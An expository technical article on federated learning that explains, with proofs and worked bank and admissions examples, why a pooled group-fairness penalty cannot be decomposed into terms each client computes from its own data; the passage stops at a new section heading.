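# Why a group-fairness penalty cannot generally be split across clients in federated learning

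## What is a group-fairness penalty, and what does federated training need from it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with separate holders, called *clients*, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client updates the model using its own records and sends the updated model, but never the records, to a server that merges the versions from all clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, where the data were photos and typed text on people's phones.

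A group-fairness penalty is a term developers add to the objective minimised in training. It raises the objective when the model treats demographic groups unequally. Computing it requires knowing how the model treats each group as a whole, which nobody in a federated system knows, because each client has data on only some members of each group. The standard training algorithm also requires the objective to be a sum in which each term depends on a single client's data.

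Several banks might want to train one model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, without sharing their customer files. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) and *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (Rychener, Kuhn and Hu, 2025) both use this credit-scoring example, which is close to practice. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues on federated credit scoring for small and medium-sized banks. Swift (2025), the bank-messaging cooperative, reported experiments with 13 financial institutions, some of which used federated learning to detect anomalous payments. The federated model was twice as effective at detecting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data, though the task was fraud detection rather than credit scoring and the ten million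 transactions were artificial.

### One round of FedAvg

Suppose $K$ banks have different customers but record the same fields about each one. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $n_k$ the number of records at bank $k$, $n$ the total number of records, and $\nu_k = n_k/n$ bank $k$'s fraction of the total. The standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (*FedAvg*) by McMahan and colleagues, repeats the following round until the model is good enough.

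1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to the banks taking part.
2. Each bank starts from $\theta$ and trains on its own customers. It takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient of the prediction loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and does this several times over.
3. Each bank sends its new parameters $\theta_k$ to the server.
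4. The server takes the weighted average $\sum_k \nu_k \theta_k$, which becomes the $\theta$ of the next round.

In the original version, the server picks a random fraction of the clients for each round, which suits millions of phones that are often offline. If the clients were a handful of banks, all of them could take part in every round.

Why should averaging models trained on different data lead anywhere useful? The answer lies in the form of the objective. An ordinary training loss is an average over individual records, so one can group the records by bank without changing the total:

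$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu_k L_k(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$ and $L_k$ is the average loss over bank $k$'s own records. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If each bank takes exactly one step of size $\eta$ on its full data, the server's average is therefore

$$\sum_k \nu_k\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_k(\theta)\big) = \theta - \eta \sum_k \nu_k \nabla L_k(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

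where the first equality uses the fact that the $\nu_k$ add up to one. This is the very step that a single computer holding all the records would have taken.

With several local steps the match is no longer exact, because after the first step each bank computes its gradients at a different point. McMahan and colleagues accepted this error to reduce communication, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one synchronised step per round. They also tested averaging on two digit-recognition networks. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg starts every round from a shared model, which is the favourable case.

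Federated training requires bank $k$ to be able to compute $\nabla L_k$ from its own data alone. McMahan and colleagues recommend the method for objectives that developers can specify "on the basis of data available on each client". Prediction loss meets this condition automatically.

### Fairness as a comparison of two distributions

Let $A$ be a sensitive attribute with two values, say $A=0$ for women and $A=1$ for men. Let $h_\theta(X)$ be the model's score for an applicant with features $X$, and let $Y=1$ mean that the applicant repays. The *group-conditional distribution* for women is the distribution of scores among women, and likewise for men. Rychener and colleagues express each of the common fairness criteria as a requirement that a chosen quantity, measured among a chosen set of people, have the same distribution in both groups.

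| Criterion | Quantity | Among whom |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | the score $h_\theta(X)$ | all applicants |
| Equal opportunity | the score $h_\theta(X)$ | applicants who repay ($Y=1$) |
| Risk parity | the prediction loss, i.e. how wrong the model is about a person | all applicants |

If the model outputs only yes or no, the approval rate fully describes the distribution of its outputs. Statistical parity then means equal approval rates across groups, and equal opportunity means equal approval rates across groups among those who would repay. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this simpler version. The *parity gap* is the approval rate for group 0 minus the rate for group 1, so it can be negative.

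With graded scores, matching the averages is not enough. Suppose every woman scores 0.5, while half the men score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but a bank that lends only to people scoring above 0.6 will approve half the men and no women.

To turn a criterion into a penalty one needs a *dissimilarity measure* $D$, a non-negative number that tells how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. For yes-or-no decisions the absolute parity gap will do. For scores, Rychener and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from the similarity of pairs of samples. The penalised objective is

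$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\big] + \lambda\,\rho\Big(D\big(P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=0},\,P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=1}\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the expected prediction loss. In the second term, $P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=a}$ is the distribution of scores in group $a$. The function $\rho$ never decreases and is zero only at zero (squaring is the usual choice). The parameter $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

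The value of $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between loss and parity gap, so it can change which model training selects. Suppose model M has a loss of 0.30 and an absolute parity gap of 0.20, while model N has a loss of 0.32 and a gap of 0.05. If $\rho$ squares the gap and $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 0.304 for M and about 0.320 for N, so training selects M. At $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 0.340 and about 0.323, so it selects N.

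The same formula gives different penalties depending on whose data go into it. A *pooled penalty* uses the group-conditional distributions of the pooled data, the union of all clients' records, which no single party sees. A *local penalty* applies the formula to one client's own records.

### How much each bank counts towards a group

The pooled data have the distribution $P = \sum_k \nu_k P_k$, where $P_k$ is the distribution at bank $k$. It is tempting to carry the weights $\nu_k$ over to each group and write the score distribution among women as the $\nu_k$-weighted average of the banks' distributions among women. In general that is wrong, and the right weights follow from the definition of conditional probability. For any range of scores $B$,

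$$P(h_\theta(X)\in B \mid A=a) = \frac{\sum_k \nu_k\, P_k(h_\theta(X)\in B,\; A=a)}{P(A=a)}.$$

Each joint probability in the numerator equals $P_k(A=a)\,P_k(h_\theta(X)\in B \mid A=a)$. Substituting this gives

$$P(h_\theta(X)\in B \mid A=a) = \sum_k \omega_k^a\, P_k(h_\theta(X)\in B \mid A=a), \qquad \omega_k^a = \frac{\nu_k\,P_k(A=a)}{P(A=a)}.$$

The weight $\omega_k^a$ is the *group share*, the fraction of all records of group $a$ that bank $k$ holds. For each group, the shares add up to one across banks because $P(A=a) = \sum_k \nu_k P_k(A=a)$. Rychener and colleagues make the same correction in their algorithm by multiplying $\nu_k$ by $P_k(A=a)/P(A=a)$. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes the share as the probability that a record from group $a$ belongs to client $k$.

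Take two banks with 100 applicants each, so that $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 0.5$. Bank 1 has 90 women and 10 men, Bank 2 has 10 women and 90 men. Bank 1's share of the women is $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9$ and its share of the men is 0.1. At Bank 2 it is the other way round. Now suppose the shared model approves 20% of the women and 20% of the men at Bank 1, and 80% of each at Bank 2. A single model can easily do this if Bank 2's customers have higher incomes. The pooled approval rates are

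- women: $0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 26\%$
- men: $0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 80\% = 74\%$

The parity gap is $-48$ percentage points. The weights $\nu_k$ would have given 50% for both groups, and so no gap. Neither bank can detect the gap from its own data, because within each bank the rate is the same for women and men. These figures come from a college-admissions example in Wang and colleagues, which has two departments instead of two banks.

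The mistake is harmless in one case, when the shares are *balanced*, meaning that each client holds the same fraction of group 0 as of group 1, $\omega_k^0 = \omega_k^1$ for all $k$. With two groups, every bank then has the same customer mix as all the banks combined, $P_k(A=0) = P(A=0)$, and both of its shares equal $\nu_k$.

However, whether the shares are balanced can depend on the fairness criterion. Equal opportunity concerns only people who repay, so its shares have to count only them, and the general version of Rychener and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. For example, if both banks have 50 women and 50 men, the shares are balanced for statistical parity. But if 30 men repay at each bank, while 45 women repay at Bank 1 and 15 at Bank 2, then Bank 1 has half of the repaying men and three quarters of the repaying women, so the shares are unbalanced for equal opportunity.

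A bank with no female customers has a share of zero among women, and the pooled comparison can still be computed. But the bank has no local penalty, because it has no women to compare with men.

### Global, local and client fairness

"Fairness" has several meanings in the federated learning literature, and two of them are unrelated to the pooled comparison above. The examples here come from Rychener and colleagues.

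*Global fairness* means that the model treats demographic groups equally in the pooled data: $P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=0} = P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=1}$. Banks seek global fairness when they want to rule out gender discrimination across the whole population of borrowers.

*Local fairness* means the model treats the groups equally within each client, so that the same equation holds for every $P_k$ separately. For example, companies that jointly train a model to rank job applicants may want it not to discriminate by race at any company.

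*Client fairness* means that the model treats the clients equally, whatever groups their data contain. For example, an app that rates photo quality should perhaps rate a similar percentage of pictures highly on every phone, or some owners will be unhappy with it. Rychener and colleagues define client fairness as equal score distributions across clients. In *Fairness Regularization in Federated Learning*, Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) instead call a model fairer when its accuracy (or another performance measure) varies less between clients. They compare only models whose average loss is close to the best attainable, since otherwise a model that performs equally badly for every client would count as fair.

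In the two-bank example, the model is locally fair because each bank approves women and men at the same rate. It is globally unfair because the pooled approval rates for women and men differ by 48 percentage points. It is also unfair between clients, in Rychener and colleagues' sense, because one bank approves 20% of its applicants and the other approves 80%. The penalised objective above uses the pooled distributions, so it penalises global unfairness.

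### What a client-wise decomposition would be

The loss half of that objective already has the form FedAvg needs. For the penalty half one would need functions $R_1, \dots, R_K$ such that

$$\rho\Big(D\big(P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=0},\,P^{h_\theta(X)\mid A=1}\big)\Big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu_k R_k(\theta),$$

where client $k$ can compute $R_k(\theta)$ from the shared model and its own data alone. This is a *client-wise decomposition* of the pooled penalty. The equation has to hold for every model and for whatever data the clients happen to hold. Without the second condition one could cheat: write Bank 2's approval rates into $R_1$ as constants, and the formula looks local, although somebody had to collect those rates from Bank 2 first (and collect them again each time the model changed).

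Given such functions, the whole objective would become

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu_k\big(L_k(\theta) + \lambda R_k(\theta)\big),$$

and ordinary FedAvg could train it. Each bank would take its local steps on $L_k + \lambda R_k$ instead of $L_k$. The server would average as before, and no message between bank and server would carry anything new. Nobody would have to learn how another bank treats its customers.

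The local penalty cannot generally serve as $R_k$. In the example, the squared parity gap is zero at each bank but $0.48^2$, or about 0.23, on the pooled data. Rychener and colleagues prove that the local penalty fails in general for every $D$ with the *identity of indiscernibles*, the property that $D$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

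## Why is the pooled penalty not the average of the clients' own penalties?

Rychener and colleagues express the idea of using the local penalty as $R_k$ in an equation, which they then refute:

$$\rho\Big(D\big(\textstyle\sum_k \nu_k P_k^{h(X)\mid A=0},\ \sum_k \nu_k P_k^{h(X)\mid A=1}\big)\Big) = \sum_k \nu_k\,\rho\Big(D\big(P_k^{h(X)\mid A=0},\,P_k^{h(X)\mid A=1}\big)\Big).$$

The left side of the equation mixes the clients' score distributions within each group and then compares the two mixtures. On the right side, each client compares its own two groups, and the server averages the results. Rychener and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.1) that if $D$ has the identity of indiscernibles, this equation cannot hold for all models $h$, all client weights $\nu_k$ and all client distributions $P_k$. The function $\rho$, which is zero only at zero, is the one from the penalised objective.

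### Two clients with opposite preferences

A claim about all models, weights and data falls to a single counterexample, and the one in the proof is small.

1. Take two clients of equal weight, $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = \tfrac12$, and any two different score distributions $Q$ and $R$.
2. At client 1, let the scores of group 0 follow $Q$ and those of group 1 follow $R$. At client 2, swap them.
3. The mixture for group 0 is $\tfrac12 Q + \tfrac12 R$, and the mixture for group 1 is $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 Q$. These are the same distribution.
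4. $D$ is zero for two identical distributions, so the left side of the equation is $\rho(0) = 0$.
5. Since $Q \neq R$, the identity of indiscernibles makes $D(Q,R)$ and $D(R,Q)$ positive. The right side, $\tfrac12\rho(D(Q,R)) + \tfrac12\rho(D(R,Q))$, is therefore positive as well.

One side is zero and the other is not, which proves the proposition.

Rychener and colleagues take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, $Q$ with mean 1 and $R$ with mean 0. Suppose the clients are two equally large banks, each with as many women (group 0) as men, and both approve every applicant who scores above 0.5. At Bank 1, women's scores follow $Q$ and men's follow $R$, so it approves 69% of its women and 31% of its men. At Bank 2 the distributions are swapped, so it approves 31% of its women and 69% of its men. Over both banks together, half the women and half the men get a loan. The pooled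 approval rates for women and men stay equal at any cut-off, because their pooled score distributions are identical.

Suppose the penalty is the squared MMD, with the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ measuring the similarity between two scores $x$ and $y$. Each bank's local penalty is then about 0.18, and so is their average, but the pooled penalty is zero. Training on the average would therefore penalise a model that already satisfies global fairness exactly.

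The proof holds under weaker assumptions than the proposition states. $D$ only has to be zero for identical distributions and positive for at least one pair, which can serve as $Q$ and $R$. It does not have to be symmetric. The result therefore also covers cruder measures of dissimilarity, such as the absolute difference between average scores. This measure lacks the identity of indiscernibles, because two groups can have the same average and very different spreads, but the two normal distributions above still make the pooled penalty differ from the average of the local penalties.

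### What the proposition leaves open

The equation in the proposition does not always hold, but it can hold on particular data. For example, if every client has the same group-conditional distributions, mixing them leaves those distributions unchanged, so the two sides are equal.

They can coincide for unlike clients too, depending on $\rho$. Take two banks of equal size with balanced shares, and let the model favour men by 10 percentage points at one and by 30 at the other. If the penalty is the absolute parity gap, the pooled penalty is 0.20, and the average of the local penalties is also 0.20. If the penalty is the squared gap, the pooled penalty is $0.20^2 = 0.04$, while the average is $(0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05$. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the local gaps. Squaring, the usual choice, therefore separates the two sides as soon as the clients' gaps differ, even if they all point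 the same way. (For clients that are merely similar one can still bound the difference.)

The proposition also applies to only one candidate for $R_k$, the local penalty, and not to other functions that a client might compute from its data.

A subtler limitation is that the left side of the equation mixes the group-conditional distributions using the client weights $\nu_k$, whereas the pooled data mix them using the group shares $\omega_k^a$. The two mixtures generally agree only when the shares are balanced. The counterexample still shows that the average of the local penalties can differ from the true pooled penalty, because the proof does not specify how many women and men each client has. If each bank has 100 of each, all the shares are one half, and the mixtures in step 3 are the true pooled distributions.

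When the shares are unbalanced, though, there are datasets on which the equation holds and the local penalties are useless all the same.

### Fair departments, unfair college

The college-admissions example by Wang and colleagues, the source of the earlier two-bank figures, is such a dataset.

| Department | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
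| B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Total | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Both local penalties are zero. The left side of the equation is also zero, because the weights $\nu_k = \tfrac12$ give each sex an acceptance rate of 50%. The true overall acceptance rates differ because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants, while most men applied to the other one.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. A pattern that appears in every part of a dataset can vanish or reverse in the combined data. Here, that pattern is equality between the groups, which holds within each client but not in the pooled data.

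The example does not depend on using the parity gap. Every $D$ gives a local penalty of zero because each department treats the sexes identically. The pooled distributions differ, so every $D$ that satisfies the identity of indiscernibles gives a positive pooled penalty.

Wang and colleagues prove that discrepancies of this kind can have almost any size. Their result covers all fairness metrics of the form

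$$F = \left|\frac{a}{b} - \frac{c}{d}\right|,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are averages that involve only members of group 0, and $c$ and $d$ are averages that involve only members of group 1. For statistical parity, $a$ is the fraction of all applicants who are women and get approval, and $b$ is the fraction who are women, so $a/b$ is the women's approval rate. Equal opportunity has the same form. So does calibration, which requires that among approved applicants the same fraction of women and men repay.

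By their Theorem 4.1, for any $C$ between 0 and 1, there are a model and client datasets such that $F = 0$ at every client and $F \ge C$ on the pooled data. There are also a model and client datasets such that $F = 0$ on the pooled data and $F \ge C$ at every client.

The proof uses the fact that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are averages over records, so the pooled value of each is the $\nu_k$-weighted average of the clients' values. But a ratio of averages generally differs from the average of the ratios. Changing the denominators can therefore change the pooled ratios even if each client's own ratios, which determine local fairness, stay fixed.

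Every client's gap can be zero while the pooled gap is close to 1. Suppose the model approves everyone at one client, where nearly all applicants are women, and rejects everyone at the other clients, where nearly all are men. Each local gap is zero because men and women at the same client have the same approval rate. But as the clients' populations become more one-sided, the pooled approval rate approaches 100% for women and zero for men. For example, suppose two banks have equally many applicants, and the model approves everyone at Bank 1 and rejects everyone at Bank 2. If a fraction $q$ of Bank 1's applicants are women and the same fraction of Bank 2's are men, the pooled gap is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, which is 0.9 at $q = 0.95$.

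The endpoint $C = 1$ cannot be reached in this direction, although the theorem includes it. If the pooled gap were exactly 1, every member of one group would be approved and no member of the other would be, so any client with members of both groups would also have a local gap of 1.

For the second half, suppose the clients form two camps, each with half of the total weight, and every client has the same mix of women and men. In one camp the model approves a fraction $C$ of the women and no men, and in the other it approves a fraction $C$ of the men and no women. Every local gap is $C$, but the pooled approval rate is $C/2$ for both groups. With two clients, this is the swap from the proof of Proposition 3.1, applied to yes-no decisions.

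Corollary 4.2 states that the pooled metric $F$ is not a linear combination of the metrics $F_k$ at each client $k$. In the admissions table, every $F_k$ is zero, so $\sum_k v_k F_k$ is zero for any constants $v_k$, but the pooled $F$ is 0.48. Reweighting the clients therefore cannot make the average equal the pooled metric.

The argument also rules out nonlinear formulas. If both departments in the table instead accepted 50% of everyone, the local gaps would still be zero, but the pooled gap would be zero too. A formula whose only inputs are the local gaps would have to return 0.48 for the first table and 0 for the second, from identical inputs. Adding the group shares as inputs would not help, because they are the same in both tables. The tables differ in the level of the acceptance rates, which is lost when groups are compared only within a department.

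### One identity for both failures

In Rychener and colleagues' counterexample, the clients are unfair but the total is fair, and the admissions table shows the reverse. A little algebra gives one formula that covers both cases.

Let $r_k^a$ be the rate of favourable predictions for group $a$ at client $k$. The pooled rate for group $a$ is $\sum_k \omega_k^a r_k^a$, so the pooled parity gap is

$$G = \sum_k \big(\omega_k^0 r_k^0 - \omega_k^1 r_k^1\big).$$

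For any four numbers, $pq - st = \tfrac12(p+s)(q-t) + \tfrac12(p-s)(q+t)$, as one can check by multiplying out. Applying this to each client gives

$$G = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac12\big(\omega_k^0+\omega_k^1\big)\big(r_k^0-r_k^1\big)}_{\text{local part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac12\big(\omega_k^0-\omega_k^1\big)\big(r_k^0+r_k^1\big)}_{\text{composition part}}.$$

The local part is a weighted average of the clients' parity gaps. If the pooled data contain equally many members of both groups, the weights are the $\nu_k$. The gaps keep their signs, so a gap in favour of women at one client can cancel a gap in favour of men at another. The clients' penalties cannot cancel, because each is positive whichever group the model favours there.

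The composition part is zero if the two groups are spread over the clients in the same proportions. It is also zero if the average rate $m_k = \tfrac12(r_k^0 + r_k^1)$ is the same at all clients, because the differences $\omega_k^0 - \omega_k^1$ add up to zero. With two clients, the composition part is $(\omega_1^0 - \omega_1^1)(m_1 - m_2)$. For the admissions table, this is $(0.9 - 0.1)(0.2 - 0.8) = -0.48$, which is the entire gap because the local part is zero.

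No client can detect the composition part by comparing its own women and men. Driving every local penalty to zero removes the local part but can still leave a composition part.

The two parts can also work against each other. Suppose a strict bank approves 20% of women and 30% of men, while a lenient bank approves 70% of women and 80% of men. Both favour men by 10 points. If the strict bank has 40% of all the women and 60% of all the men, the pooled approval rate is 50% for each group. If the strict bank instead has 20% of the women and 80% of the men, the pooled rates are 60% for women and 40% for men, so the pooled gap favours women even though each bank favours men.

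| Case | Local part | Composition part | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions with the groups swapped, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admissions table | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Strict bank has 40% of women, 60% of men | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Strict bank has 20% of women, 80% of men | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

In the last case, local fairness makes the pooled gap worse if the banks achieve it by raising women's approval rates to match men's. The strict bank then approves 30% of both women and men, and the lenient bank approves 80% of both. Across the two banks, 70% of women and 40% of men get a loan, so the pooled gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

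The identity applies to score distributions as well as approval rates. If $r_k^a$ is the probability that a member of group $a$ at client $k$ has a score in some range, the identity gives the pooled difference for that range, and applying it to every range covers the whole distribution. A client with no members of one group has no rate for that group. Any number inserted in its place gives the correct total, since the client's share of that group is zero, but the division of the total into two parts then depends on the number chosen.

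Demographers have long used the same algebra. As *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* recounts, Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two groups' overall rates into differences in their rates within subgroups and differences in their composition. Another version of her method has a third component for the interaction of the two, which the formula above divides equally between its parts. *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups* (Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós, 2024) applies her 1955 method to the gap in life expectancy between Spanish women and men, with education levels as the subgroups, corresponding to clients in federated learning.

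Riffe and colleagues warn that one may interpret only the total of the composition part, not the term of a single subgroup. The admissions table shows why. Counted in acceptances, department A's term is $+0.16$ and department B's is $-0.64$, which suggests that B is the source of women's disadvantage. Counted in rejections, the same data give women an excess of $+0.48$, with $+0.64$ from A and $-0.16$ from B, so A looks responsible. If a server used these terms to identify the client responsible for a disparity, the answer would depend on whether it counted successes or failures.

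Wang and colleagues state in the 2023 version of their paper, as Theorem 4.3, that the pooled gap can be zero for *every* choice of client weights only if all clients have one common rate for both groups. The identity shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each department has as many women as men, and A accepts 20% of each group while B accepts 80%, both parts of the identity are zero whatever the departments' sizes, although their rates differ. The proof wrongly infers from $w^{\mathsf T} M w = 0$ for all weight vectors $w$ that the matrix $M$ is zero. The premise implies only that $M_{ij} = -M_{ji}$.

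### The same difference in bits

Hamman and Dutta give an exact expression for the difference between the pooled penalty and the average of the local ones when unfairness is measured by *mutual information*, the amount of information (in bits) that one variable gives about another. Let $\hat Y$ be the model's yes-no decision and $S$ the client a person belongs to. The pooled penalty is $I(A;\hat Y)$, the information the decision gives about a person's group $A$. It is zero exactly when statistical parity holds in the pooled data. The average of the clients' penalties, weighted by $\nu_k$, is the conditional mutual information $I(A;\hat Y\mid S)$, the information the decision gives about the group when the client is already known.

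Hamman and Dutta split both quantities into non-negative terms:

$$I(A;\hat Y) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(A;\hat Y \mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

*Unique disparity* is information about the group that the decision carries and the client's identity does not. *Redundant disparity* is information that both carry. *Masked disparity* becomes available only to someone who knows the decision and the client together. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

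$$I(A;\hat Y) - I(A;\hat Y\mid S) = \text{redundant} - \text{masked}.$$

The pooled penalty can be larger or smaller than the average of the clients' own penalties, and it equals that average whenever redundant and masked disparity are equal.

Their loan examples isolate each term. In one, women make up 90% of one client's applicants and men 90% of the other's, and the model approves no one at the first client and everyone at the second. The pooled penalty is 0.53 bits, all of it redundant, and the average of the local penalties is zero. The admissions table shows the same effect with a smaller pooled penalty, about 0.17 bits. In another loan example, both clients have the same mix of women and men, but the model approves only men at one and only women at the other. The pooled penalty is then zero, while the average of the local penalties is 1 bit, the maximum, all of it masked.

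Redundant disparity can be zero when the composition part is not. When the strict bank has 40% of the women and 60% of the men, the composition part is $+0.10$ and offsets the local part. The pooled mutual information is then zero, and since its two terms cannot be negative, redundant disparity is zero too. The information terms measure what remains after the local and composition parts offset each other, while the identity gives the size of each part.

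To see which terms occur in trained models, Hamman and Dutta ran FedAvg on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. They divided the records between two clients and varied the proportion of women at each. Unique disparity was highest when women made up about a third of each client's records, as they do in the full dataset, so the pooled and local penalties largely measured the same thing. As the division became more uneven, unique disparity fell, while redundant and masked disparity both rose. In a separate test, they arranged the records so that high income was increasingly associated with men at one client and with women at the other. Masked disparity and the local penalties both rose.

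## Could each client use some other function of its own data?

Proposition 3.1 by Rychener and colleagues rules out only one way of dividing the pooled penalty among clients, the weighted average of their local penalties. A bank could compute many other things from its own customers' scores, such as their averages, a full histogram or the output of a second neural network, but none of these can add up to the pooled penalty across banks. The proof below extends Rychener and colleagues' counterexample from one case to four, and they did not publish it.

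### What a client may use

In a client-wise decomposition, each client $k$ contributes a term $g_k(\theta, Z_k)$, where $Z_k$ are its records, and the terms add up to the pooled penalty for every model $\theta$ and every combination of datasets. (Here $g_k$ stands for the earlier $\nu_k R_k$.)

A term is *computable from one client's data* if its only inputs are the shared model and that client's own records. Bank 1 may know in advance how many banks there are, how large they are and how the penalty works. Its function $g_1$ may differ from Bank 2's, take negative values, need any amount of computing time and be unrelated to fairness. But if the model and Bank 1's records stay the same, the value of $g_1$ must also stay the same, whatever records Bank 2 holds.

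The equation has to hold even for the random parameters from which training can start, and these contain no information about anyone's customers. So it does not help that Bank 1 might infer something about Bank 2 from $\theta$ after a few rounds of training, when the model reflects everyone's data.

### Four cases

Suppose two banks each have data on 50 women (group 0) and 50 men, so the group shares are balanced. The model is fixed, and $Q$ and $R$ are two different score distributions. Each bank holds one of two possible datasets. In dataset $a$, women's scores follow $Q$ and men's follow $R$. In dataset $b$, the distributions are swapped.

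If both banks hold $a$, the pooled distributions are $Q$ for women and $R$ for men. If both hold $b$, they are $R$ and $Q$. If one bank holds $a$ and the other $b$, we are back at the published counterexample, and the pooled penalty is zero. Leaving out $\theta$, which is the same throughout, a client-wise decomposition would have to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
g_1(a) + g_2(a) &= \rho(D(Q,R)) > 0,\\
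g_1(b) + g_2(b) &= \rho(D(R,Q)) > 0,\\
g_1(a) + g_2(b) &= 0,\\
g_1(b) + g_2(a) &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The sum of the first two equations and the sum of the last two have the same left side, $g_1(a)+g_1(b)+g_2(a)+g_2(b)$. Their right sides are a positive number and zero, so no such functions exist.

Suppose all women score 0.8 and all men score 0.2 in dataset $a$, and the reverse in dataset $b$. The penalty is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores.

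| Bank 1, Bank 2 | Women's average | Men's average | Signed gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $a$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.36 |
| $b$, $b$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$, $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$ in the first two rows and to $0 + 0 = 0$ in the last two. A sum of separate client terms would give the same total for both pairs.

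Suppose Bank 1's data change from $a$ to $b$. The penalty falls by 0.36 if Bank 2 holds $a$, and rises by 0.36 if Bank 2 holds $b$. Any $g_1$ would have to change by the same amount in both cases, because it depends only on Bank 1's data. The penalty has what statisticians call an *interaction*, which *Function Trees* (2024) defines as a case where the effect of changing one input depends on the value of another.

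Mutual information does not split into a sum of terms that each depend on one client's data either. In the loan example by Hamman and Dutta where the model approves only men at one client and only women at the other, the pooled penalty was zero. In another of their examples, the model approves only men at both clients, and the pooled penalty is 1 bit. Swapping men and women in either example leaves its penalty unchanged, so adding the original and swapped penalties gives $0 + 0$ for the first example and $1 + 1$ for the second. If the penalty split, these totals would be equal, because both would include each client's term for approving only men and its term for approving only women.

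### The general test

The comparison of four cases is an instance of a general test for whether a function of two inputs is a sum of one-input functions. As Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, explain, $f(x,y)$ has the form $g(x) + h(y)$ exactly when

$$f(s,u) + f(t,v) = f(s,v) + f(t,u)$$

for any two values $s, t$ of the first input and any two values $u, v$ of the second. The four points are the corners of a rectangle, and the equation compares the sums over its two diagonals. (For smooth functions of numbers, this is equivalent to a zero mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$.) One rectangle with unequal sums is enough to show that $f$ does not split.

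If a function does split, there is a recipe for finding its terms, which *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses to break an unknown formula into smaller ones. Choose reference values $x_0$ and $y_0$, and write

$$f(x,y) = \big[f(x,y_0) - f(x_0,y_0)\big] + f(x_0,y).$$

Each bank could compute the pooled penalty as if the other bank held an agreed reference dataset of synthetic customers, and the server could add the results and subtract a constant. With dataset $a$ as the reference for both banks, this method gives the correct penalty in three of the four cases. When both banks hold $b$, it gives $0 + 0 - 0.36 = -0.36$, but the true penalty is $+0.36$.

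### More clients, and gradients instead of values

The result extends to any number of clients $K$. We can divide the clients into two blocs, with the same number of women in each bloc and the same number of men in each, and give every client in a bloc the same type of dataset. If the penalty were a sum of $K$ client terms, adding the terms within each bloc would make it a sum of two bloc terms, which the four cases rule out.

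Individual pairs of clients also interact, though weakly when there are many clients. If everyone at eight of ten equal banks scores 0.5 and the other two banks both hold $a$, the pooled averages are 0.56 for women and 0.44 for men, so the squared gap is 0.0144. The two diagonals then sum to 0.0288 and 0. Checking every pair is also sufficient. *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (Varando, Bielza and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem which implies that a function of many inputs, each with finitely many possible values, is a sum of one-input terms exactly when every pair of inputs passes the rectangle test for all values of the other inputs.

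FedAvg needs only the penalty's gradient, not its value, but the same test shows that the gradient cannot be split into update directions that each bank computes from its own data. Let the model be $h_\theta(x) = 0.5 + \theta x$, where $x$ is $1$ for people with a high income and $-1$ for everyone else. At $\theta = 0.3$ the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the table. When both banks hold the same type of dataset, the squared gap is $(2\theta)^2 = 4\theta^2$, and its derivative is $8\theta = 2.4$. When they hold different types, the penalty is zero for every $\theta$, and so is its derivative. The derivatives therefore total 4.8 over the two same-type cases and 0 over the two mixed cases, whereas the totals would be equal if the gradient split.

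Random terms do not work either. If each bank added noise or sampled its customers, and the terms summed to the penalty on average, then their expected values would be functions of the banks' own data that sum to the penalty exactly.

### Why a signed gap escapes

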